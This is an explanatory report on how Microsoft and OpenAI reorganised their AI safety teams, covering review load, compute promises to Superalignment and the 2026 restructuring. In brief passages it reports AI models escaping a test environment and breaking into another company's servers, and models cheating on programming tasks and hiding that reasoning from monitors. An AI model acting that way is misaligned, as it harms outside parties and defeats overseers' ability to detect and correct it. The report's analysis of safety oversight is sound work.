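# How AI companies reorganise around engineering talent and product speed, and what this does to safety work

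## Safety work inside an AI company and how a reorganisation can change it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ some people to build models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots, and others to find out whether those models are safe. Since 2023 the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, have reorganised repeatedly to release models faster. Between them they have merged laboratories, cut layers of management, concentrated resources on small groups of engineers, and moved or dissolved safety teams. Their managers often cite talent density, the idea that a few highly skilled people achieve more than a large mixed team, or the advantages of a flat structure, which has few management layers and many staff per manager.

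Safety work here means both research on making AI systems safe and the testing, review and monitoring of particular models and products. People disagree about how the reorganisations have affected it, partly because most of the evidence comes from leaks, interviews and the companies' own publications.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team is an early case that shows most of the difficulties. Its engineers, designers and philosophers worked to turn the company's AI principles into product design. According to Platformer's March 2023 news report *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had roughly 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members on a video call that it was eliminating the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people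 at the time.

In the October cut, Microsoft moved most of the team's members to other parts of the company. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, according to audio that Platformer obtained. He said the pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because the pressures had not changed. He also denied that the team was going away, although the central hub was gone about five months later. He said the team was "evolving", with more of the effort going into individual product teams and the hub giving up some of its responsibilities.

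Microsoft replied that its Office of Responsible AI, the central unit that writes the company's rules for AI, remained active. It added that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its principles, in that office and across product teams. Former members of the disbanded team did not dispute the numbers. They complained that product staff would read the office's principles and have no idea how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them how. The two accounts can both be true, because a company can give more people some responsibility for AI safety and still lose the group that knew how to apply the rules to an actual design.

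The office is now central to a large review operation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 "Sensitive Uses" reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, covering cases where foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Over the same twelve months, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about ten every working day, so they cannot all have been deep reviews. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and an automated system then directs them to the requirements that apply.

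"Responsible AI champions" inside the product groups handle day-to-day implementation, much as Montgomery had described. A council of corporate vice presidents above them holds quarterly oversight meetings. It is led jointly by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery had relayed in 2022.

### Who does what in an AI developer

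Job titles vary between companies, but the division of labour is broadly similar. Research staff design and train models. Product staff turn a trained model into something people can use, and their managers usually control the schedule. Safety researchers study general problems, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its user, and their results may take years to reach a product. Pre-release testers look for dangers in a particular model before launch. Much of their work is red teaming, which means attacking a system the way a hostile user would. Responsible-AI and policy staff write internal rules, check products against them and deal with regulators.

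Pre-release review is the set of tests and decisions that a model or product must pass before launch. Two kinds of public document relate to this review. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and known risks.

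In practice, the roles overlap. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One described engineers doing research and researchers writing software tools. Others spent much of their week making friends in product teams, which was not in any job description, so they could learn what those teams were about to build.

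The phrase "pace of safety work" causes a lot of confusion because it can mean either how fast safety research advances or how much review each release gets before it ships. A company that moves its testers onto research projects may speed up the research while checking each launch less. So an executive who says safety work has accelerated and a departing tester who says reviews have become thinner may both be right about the same reorganisation.

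### Five things a reorganisation can alter

A reorganisation can change who does safety work, how much time they have for each release, what access they have to models under development, what authority they have to delay a launch, and how independent they are from the people who want to ship.

Staff numbers are the easiest of these to report, but they are a poor guide on their own. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) drew on 25 interviews, most of them with people in responsible-AI jobs at technology companies. They found that frequent reorganisations cut these workers off from institutional knowledge and from the relationships their work depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. A reorganisation can therefore set safety work back even if it preserves every safety post.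 The damage is probably worse in a flat structure. Earlier research cited by Ali and colleagues suggests that people in such structures settle decisions more through dialogue and influence than through rank, so a reviewer without rank loses most of her power when she loses her contacts.

The time reviewers have for each release depends on their review load, meaning the number and complexity of the releases they must assess. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each work 220 days a year, for a total of 4,400 person-days. It makes 10 releases a year, so each gets 440 person-days of review. The company then reorganises for speed and makes 25 releases a year, which reduces the time for each to 176 person-days. If management responds by hiring ten more reviewers, each release gets 264.

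| Reviewers (invented figures) | Releases a year | Person-days per release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 440 |
| 20 | 25 | 176 |
| 30 | 25 | 264 |
| 50 | 25 | 440 |

With 30 reviewers, the company can truthfully say it has 50% more safety reviewers than before. But each release gets only 264 person-days of review, 40% less than the original 440. Restoring the original level would take 50 reviewers.

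The example treats all releases as alike, but a minor update may need only a fraction of the checking that a new model needs. Good automated tests also let one person do what several did before. More complex models add work, since a model that can operate a computer by itself needs tests that a plain chatbot never did. A count of person-days also doesn't show when the work can start. Ali and colleagues heard that product teams often came to ethics staff at the end of development, with the model already trained and the launch date close. By then even a large team can do little more than rush.

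Real companies seldom publish enough to fill in such a table. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) records 300 Sensitive Uses submissions in 2023 and more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. The latest annual count of submissions is at least 50% higher. Microsoft would need 50% more reviewers or considerably better tools to give each case the attention it got in 2023. Its 2026 account of the programme's people and processes gives no headcount, so the change in time per case is unknown.

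Access means being able to see and test a model, and to know the plans for it, while there is still time to change something. Ahlawat and colleagues quote a member of a team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product: "what we were supposed to do is go out and find the products". A scientist at another company, where practices were fairly well established, had joined several product teams for recent projects. Each team brought in the scientist's group at a different stage and let it see a different amount. This kind of access depends on goodwill, and a reorganisation can end it even if nobody intends that.

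Someone with full access may still have no power to act on what they find. Authority to delay is the recognised power of a person or team to postpone or stop a release. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly lacked this authority, and wanted leadership to let them require changes before launch. A former engineer told the researchers that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team when it opposed a product launch. Product managers responded politely to recommendations and then cited the deadline.

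Microsoft's team could likewise give advice but not make the final decision. In 2022 it wrote a memo warning that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists from little more than their names. The team proposed blocking those names as prompts and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing either. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

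A safety team's independence depends largely on its reporting line, the chain of managers that decides its budget, priorities and promotions. If that chain runs through the executive responsible for the launch, a tester who finds a serious problem must report it to the person with the most to lose from a delay. This can affect safety work even if nobody suppresses a finding. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues called being loud about putting on the brakes "a risky thing to do", because the process made no provision for it. Another left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, expecting that he would one day have to act as a whistleblower with no protection.

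### Separate teams and embedded staff

In many reorganisations, the main choice is whether safety staff work in a separate team or are embedded in a research or product team. A separate safety team has its own head, has safety as its main task and does not build the product it assesses. Embedded safety staff report to the leader of the team they work in.

Embedding tends to improve access. Embedded staff hear about a change when their colleagues do, have the same tools, and can alter a design while that is still easy. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams placed inside product or engineering groups knew more about upcoming products and could direct their effort to the riskier ones. Scale is another argument for embedding. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not possibly keep auditing every product, and that his teams had their own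 standards and launch reviews. His argument has some force with 2,500 releases a year, but he also denied ever having noticed an ethical problem near a launch, even though academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Embedded reviewers can gradually lose independence, since their manager is also the person trying to ship the product. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics staff who got changes made by presenting them as product quality or preparation for regulation. This worked, but it narrowed their job to problems that fitted one of those descriptions, which the researchers call "minimum viable ethics". An interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This approach is sensible when the concern really is a defect, but less useful when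 the right advice is not to build the product.

A separate team tends to have the opposite strengths. Its head need not report to the product's leader, which makes it easier to defend an unwelcome finding, and its members' promotions need not depend on the launch. But the team has to ask engineers for information, and busy engineers can delay answering. It is also an easy target in a reorganisation because its cost is visible and it has no product of its own.

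The evidence for these tendencies is thin. The companies in both interview studies are anonymous, and Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews between February and July 2023. The interviewees worked more on issues such as fairness and misinformation than on the dangerous capabilities that now worry the leading developers. The tendencies can also have exceptions. A separate team that answers to an impatient chief executive may be less independent than an embedded tester whose manager cares about safety, and a rule that no model ships without the central team's approval would quickly give that team access.

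Some companies mix the two. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company released a voice feature for its Copilot assistant. The central Sensitive Uses team coordinated internal and external red teaming of both the underlying model and the finished application. The product team then ran further measurements and blocked output that strayed too far from the approved voices. Microsoft said in 2024 that red teamers independent of the product team test the generative applications it considers high-risk. In this arrangement, central staff get access because the review process requires it, and product staff make most of the fixes.

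Another option, common in banks and other large firms, is internal audit. Usually, the people who build a product manage its risks, a second group of risk specialists advises and monitors them, and auditors check the work of both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) explains that the auditors stay independent of management by reporting directly to the governing body, typically the board. At that time, medium-sized AI research laboratories usually had no such team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends creating one but concedes that it adds friction and that senior management can capture it. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), auditors need to see enough technical information to provide good assurance, but sharing it beyond the existing security perimeter is itself a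 risk.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Judging a reorganisation is difficult without comparing safety work before and after it, but people can easily get this comparison wrong.

Leaks are selective because people leak when they are angry or alarmed. Nobody has a reason to call a reporter about a team that moved to a new department and carried on happily. The Microsoft recording is good evidence of what Montgomery said, but it is much harder to establish what else he told his staff that autumn or what the transferred members achieved in their new posts. Repetition can also make one leak look like several. Fortune (2023) said it was easy to read the layoff as the removal of "bothersome friction", but its account of the pressure for speed came from the same audio, via Platformer. Interviews are selective too. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews,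 and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Company statements are selective in the opposite direction from leaks. When asked about one team, Microsoft gave a total for the whole firm.

Companies also grow while they reorganise. If a safety team doubles in size while the company triples, the team becomes a smaller share of the staff. Some people cite the team's growth and others cite its smaller share, but neither figure measures how much checking a release received, as the review-load example shows.

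The models under review also change. Nearly 70% of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses cases in 2023 involved generative AI. By 2025–26 more than 30% involved agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with some autonomy. Because the cases in the two periods are different in kind, even a perfect count of reviewers and cases would not show whether review had become more or less adequate. Similarly, if a new model causes more incidents than its predecessor, the reorganisation may be to blame, or the model may be more capable or have more users.

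The hardest problem in judging a reorganisation's effects is that no one sees what would have happened without it. Employees say Microsoft left artists' names unblocked in Bing Image Creator, but the team's weak authority explains this at least as well as its loss of staff. The team wrote its memo in 2022, and the tool launched that October, the same month as the cut. A team of 30 might have written the same memo with the same result. Microsoft might also have shipped its OpenAI products just as fast with the team intact, since the pressure came from the top of the company and from competition with Google.

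Under these conditions, counts of both reviewers and releases at two dates are more useful than either count alone. A documented case in which a reviewer stopped a launch, or tried to and failed, is direct evidence of how much authority that reviewer had. A before-and-after comparison is more reliable when a company changes one reporting line while its products and rate of release stay roughly the same, but a company that reorganises for speed rarely keeps its rate of release the same.

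## OpenAI, 2023 to early 2026: separate safety teams created and dissolved

OpenAI dissolved three specialised teams between May 2024 and early 2026. The first was Superalignment, which studied how to control future systems much smarter than people and lasted about ten months. AGI Readiness, a policy team, followed in October 2024, and Mission Alignment, a small group that promoted the company's mission, ended in early 2026. The teams' jobs had little in common, although people often list them as one series of disbanded safety teams. Superalignment is the most informative case because OpenAI promised its work a fifth of the company's computing power, which outsiders can compare with what the staff say they received.

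### The Superalignment team

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2023 OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, explained that people could not reliably judge the answers of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The company thought such a system could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. It gave a new team four years to solve the problem.

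The researchers planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. They would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the models, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods detected the misalignment.

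Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, who already ran the company's alignment research. Most of Leike's earlier team joined them, according to a post by Leike quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). So Superalignment was partly an existing team with a new name, a more senior leader and a promise of far more resources. It still had about 25 members when it closed.

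Superalignment was a separate safety team that did research rather than pre-release review. OpenAI described this research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Closing the team could therefore slow safety research without reducing the number of people testing the next release. Reports that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024 are about the pre-release work.

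The team's position weakened in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said that he played no further part in directing it, and that he had been the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing budget.

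In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024), the company was merging the team into its broader research.

### The promise of 20% of the computing power

Computing power, or compute, limits what an alignment researcher can try. Testing an idea about controlling a large model usually requires training or running large models, and many other teams at an AI company want the same chips. A safety team's compute budget is therefore a better measure of its capacity than its headcount.

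The team got far less than a fifth, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which management reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

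OpenAI's announcement had not named an executive above the two leaders, but this account shows who controlled their resources. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Murati also often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. Even a team with a well-known leader can depend on executives who also have to supply the product side.

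A later and more precise estimate, from a 2026 New Yorker report relayed by Tech Brew, is that the team received only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Old chips make the shortfall worse than the percentage suggests, because they do less work in the same time and may be impractical for the largest models.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. In the body of the announcement, OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said that nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, and offered several possible readings. The table compares each reading with OpenAI's capacity in July 2023.

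| Reading of the promise | Due in year one | Due in year four | Would 1–2% in year one satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | No |
| 5% a year | 5% | 5% | No |
| 1–2% for three years, then the rest | 1–2% | 14–17% | Yes |

The last reading could make sense if the plan was to build an automated researcher and then run it at scale, because most of the computing would come late. But Leike had publicly welcomed the promise, saying 20% "is not a small amount", which would be an odd way to describe 1% for the next three years. OpenAI closed the team in the first year, so nobody could find out whether a large final allocation was coming.

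It is also unclear who was meant to receive the compute. OpenAI's announcement first introduced the new team and dedicated the compute "to this effort". Later, it dedicated the compute to the alignment problem, called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" and said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore count other groups' alignment experiments towards the total, but this would not justify the refusals of the team's own requests.

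The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount of compute promised. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 300 a year later. Twenty units would be 20% of the first total and less than 7% of the second, so the company could keep its promise while alignment's share of its compute fell by two thirds. This could explain a complaint based on the team's share of current capacity, but it does not explain the complaint from Kahn's sources, who said the team never got anything close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

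All six sources were anonymous. They said they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and some may have been angry about the team's closure. But they agreed on the central point and described a budget process in detail, and Leike said under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team's share of computing power was almost certainly far below 20%. It is less certain whether the company had broken its promise by May 2024, although it had under two of the three readings in the table.

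The sources disagreed about when the team's problems with access to compute began. Five said that access got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman. If so, the safety team lost resources because its patron, Sutskever, lost a power struggle. Another said the team had these problems from the start, which would mean the company was not meeting its announced commitment even while Sutskever was in favour. The accounts could both be partly true if access was poor from the start and later got worse.

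### Leike's criticism and OpenAI's reply

On 17 May 2024 Leike gave reasons for resigning in a series of posts on X. The best-known line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that crucial research was getting harder to do, and that the disagreements had reached a "breaking point". Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarises the complaint as too few resources and too little say over the company's work. Leike told staff that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, and did not urge them to leave too.

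Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described a different approach, with "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read their post as calling for much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to making future models safe.

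There is a reasonable case for integrating safety researchers into other teams. Methods for controlling a system that does not yet exist are hard to check, and researchers who work beside the people training the next model can try their ideas on it. OpenAI also said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But integration makes a commitment harder to audit. Somebody can compare the budget of a 25-person team with what the company promised. Once the team's members are spread across the research division, even a sympathetic executive might struggle to say how much compute goes to alignment.

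OpenAI's publications offer one way to test the reply. The team's main result before the dissolution came from a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. The stronger model generally did better than the weaker one, but worse than it would have done if trained on correct answers. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

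OpenAI kept publishing alignment papers after May 2024. In June, Gao and colleagues published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, on finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4, and McAleese and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, on training a model to help people spot errors in code. Both list Leike as an author, so they mostly show the old team's work before it closed.

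Later papers are better evidence. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, December 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models to think through written safety rules before answering. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues used one model to read another's written reasoning and detect cheating on programming tasks. They also found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide that reasoning. Bowen Baker, who was also an author of the December 2023 paper, was still doing alignment research at OpenAI over a year later.

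The work therefore continued, and the claim of integration is at least partly true. The research had also moved in the direction Altman and Brockman described, towards models that OpenAI was training or already selling. The papers are not enough to determine whether a properly funded Superalignment team would have produced more alignment research, because they don't report how much compute OpenAI devoted to the subject, and a company that is growing quickly may publish more on every subject. They also don't show how much influence safety researchers had, which was the other half of Leike's complaint, because a researcher can publish an excellent paper on how models cheat without having any say in whether the company releases a model.

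### AGI Readiness

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a largely autonomous system that does most paid work better than people. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a former member, later told a court that the team's concerns included the danger of a few companies controlling too much of the technology. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the hearing, she said the team also considered how to reduce AGI's risks.

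Miles Brundage, the team's leader, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after six years. His message to colleagues, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduces in full, is the best evidence of what happened to the team. The economic research group, until recently part of the team, was about to move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members would go to various teams, and Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was building. Brundage gave no headcount, so it isn't possible to say how many people stayed on the same work.

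Brundage's title was senior adviser, and he said his advice was for executives and the board. That gave him access to the top of the company but no recognised power to delay a release. He had once worked on safety testing methods and current governance questions, but by the end his job covered only preparations for AGI. Meyer suggests that he had been "layered", a Silicon Valley term for when a growing company puts senior recruits above its early employees. Meyer also guesses that losing the economists may have been the final straw. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions.

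Brundage's reasons were milder than Leike's. He wanted more independence and thought he could have more impact outside industry. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, but said the constraints had become too much for him. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI and welcomed its growing investment in safety culture. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

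This looks more like the loss of an internal critic than a cut in technical safety research, but reassignment did not preserve all of the work. OpenAI let team members look for other jobs inside the company. Campbell told the court that none of the openings would have let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* describes a team OpenAI later created, Strategic Futures, which reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Its remit includes policy on catastrophic risk and the effects of AI on jobs, as well as governance inside the company. This overlaps heavily with what Brundage's team did, so OpenAI apparently still saw a need for that work.

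### Mission Alignment

The third team is the weakest example of a safety cut, partly because its name is misleading. The team promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam, a former safety researcher, would lead it. OpenAI (2026) describes Achiam's job as helping the organisation with "defining and evangelizing the mission", which is quite different from researching whether a model does what people intend.

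Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The writer disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor, but OpenAI confirmed the change. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), the company said the members had moved to other roles and described the decision as a routine reorganisation. People doing similar work across the company might have adequately replaced so small a team, but outsiders cannot check this.

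Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, studying how AI will change the world. Achiam's announcement of the role, *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, mentions having most recently been head of Mission Alignment but not the team's closure. Only one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet, joined Achiam. Achiam did not stay in the role long. In July 2026 WIRED reported that Achiam was leaving the company, and OpenAI had not named a successor, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

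Some coverage made the closure of Mission Alignment sound more serious than it was. Ropek's article originally said the team worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ftrain quotes a different opening from the same article, which says the team communicated the company's mission to the public and its own employees. The second version fits OpenAI's description of Achiam's job, and the first probably confused Mission Alignment with a separate team that does alignment research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, written when OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. However, Mission Alignment inherited projects from AGI Readiness, and its published purpose does not include Superalignment's research.

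### What the resignations can establish

Leike, Sutskever and Brundage were the best known of a much larger group who left OpenAI. At least six other safety researchers left in the few months up to May 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. That August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. Obsolete later changed this to "more than half", a small difference that makes the losses sound more severe.

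Both figures count only the people who left. OpenAI's total staff grew from about 770 to 1,700 in roughly a year, so it may have filled many of the vacancies. New staff would still have needed time to learn the company's systems and build the working relationships that Ali and colleagues found so important. A high departure rate is good evidence of lost experience, but much weaker evidence of how many people were doing safety work at the end of the year.

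People who resign, like people who leak, are a self-selected group, because those who think management is handling safety well tend to stay. Some who left OpenAI also moved to companies that benefited from the contrast with it. Leike joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety, and Sutskever founded a company to build safe superintelligence. Their criticisms may still be right, but this is a reason to rely more on their particular claims than on their general verdicts. Leike was in a good position to know whether his team could get enough compute. It is a broader judgement whether OpenAI as a whole had put products ahead of safety, and someone working on product safety might have seen it differently.

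Campbell's testimony also needs to be read with care. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment were to close. OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment that May, so either Campbell or the reporter combined two separate events. Her account of looking for another job inside OpenAI is more reliable, because it concerns her own experience and does not depend on the date. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports, but Musk's case was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict is not evidence of how much compute a research team received.

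Until May 2024 OpenAI also required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kokotajlo refused to sign and helped make the terms public. People who left quietly before May 2024 may have had no complaint, or may have stayed silent to protect a large part of their pay.

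## OpenAI since July 2026: safety teams placed under the head of research

The three teams that OpenAI dissolved between 2024 and early 2026 mostly did research or gave advice. In July 2026 the company reorganised the people who test and review its models before release. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one research executive.

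In a memo seen by WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent head, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers, but nobody has shown that this caused the reorganisation.

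### The new reporting line

Before July, model testers reported up to Heidecke. They now report up through Jain and then Glaese to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. Chen also runs the research that produces the models, so one executive oversees both the people who train a model and the people who check it.

It is unclear whom Heidecke reported to. If it was Chen, the safety teams were already part of research, and the main effect of the reorganisation was to put Glaese between Chen and the head of safety. If it was Altman or an executive outside research, the teams lost a reporting line to the top that bypassed the research managers, which would be a much bigger loss of independence.

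Glaese's background is somewhat reassuring because she was already head of alignment and had not worked only on making models more capable. But Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* describes the new post as covering both research and safety teams. A manager responsible for both has to choose which teams get priority when chips or staff are short.

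In his memo, Chen attributed the change to the pace of releases. He wrote that the demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". A set of tests that takes three weeks fits easily into a three-month release cycle but fills most of a one-month cycle.

Integration could help because safety staff who sit with the researchers can start testing during training, but it does not add reviewers. To know whether each model now gets more or less checking, outsiders would need the number of reviewers and releases before and after July.

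### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and designed ways to contain those dangers. OpenAI disputes part of this account. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) covers both the report and the company's denial of 18 August.

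| Question | Financial Times (via TNW) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, it closed at the end of July | Yes |
| Who handles each danger? | Senior staff, divided by subject | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| Where do they work? | In existing teams | All report to Jain |

Both sides accept that senior specialists now handle risks by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether the specialists still form a team.

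The specialists' reporting line matters more than the name. TNW's original article, which the site left unchanged beneath the denial, places them inside the teams that ship the product. That would make them embedded safety staff, whereas OpenAI says they report to the head of safety. The "existing teams" may be Jain's own, in which case both accounts are roughly right and the dispute is mostly about the word "disbanded". TNW admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing but did not.

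There is better evidence that the team lost its full-time head. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness. About five months later Scandinaro moved to a narrower job, studying the implications of AI that improves itself. In its denial, OpenAI mentioned the subject leaders and Jain but no successor, so Jain seems to have taken on catastrophic risk as a whole in addition to all the other safety work. The post had also turned over in 2025, when an earlier head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left it to become an intern on a healthcare team, as Obsolete reported.

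Dividing the work by subject could leave a gap. If a new model fell just short of the danger threshold in both cybersecurity and biology, each specialist could pass it in good faith, although the combination might worry someone who looked at both results. TNW argues that no single team now has the whole picture. That may go too far, because OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff. Obsolete reported in 2025 that the company had consolidated its safety governance under this group, so its members could be the ones who consider the results together. But a committee that meets to review finished assessments cannot fully replace someone who works on the question full-time, and safety-critical industries often use overlapping checks for this reason.

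TNW also gives the usual argument for dividing the work, which is that nobody may act on warnings filed with a central team, while specialists who sit near the engineers can get a problem fixed. This is a good argument for embedding specialists if they keep a boss of their own.

The assessments seem to have continued. On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The old team may have done much of the testing behind that decision, so it is better evidence that the assessments continued than that the new arrangement works well.

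The company described the July change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Altman had told staff to give up "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, among the departures from safety and ethics jobs. These may be part of a wider turnover among executives, since TNW cites a Business Insider count of twelve who left OpenAI in 2026, including the chief revenue officer. To tell whether safety leaders left at a higher rate than the rest, we would need to know how many there were to begin with.

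### The August slowdown

OpenAI's actions over the following months are the best evidence against the view that the reorganisation weakened safety work. On 18 August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller tests and gathered evidence that the models were behaving as intended.

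OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring, in which automated systems watch models for dangerous behaviour, used roughly 20% of the computing power that went into running the monitored models. Unlike the 20% that OpenAI promised to Superalignment, this share applies only to monitored work, and it goes to watching current models rather than to research on future ones. It is still a large ongoing commitment from a company whose managers had routinely refused Superalignment's requests for extra chips. OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments first, while many other Astra workloads waited. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, likewise reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

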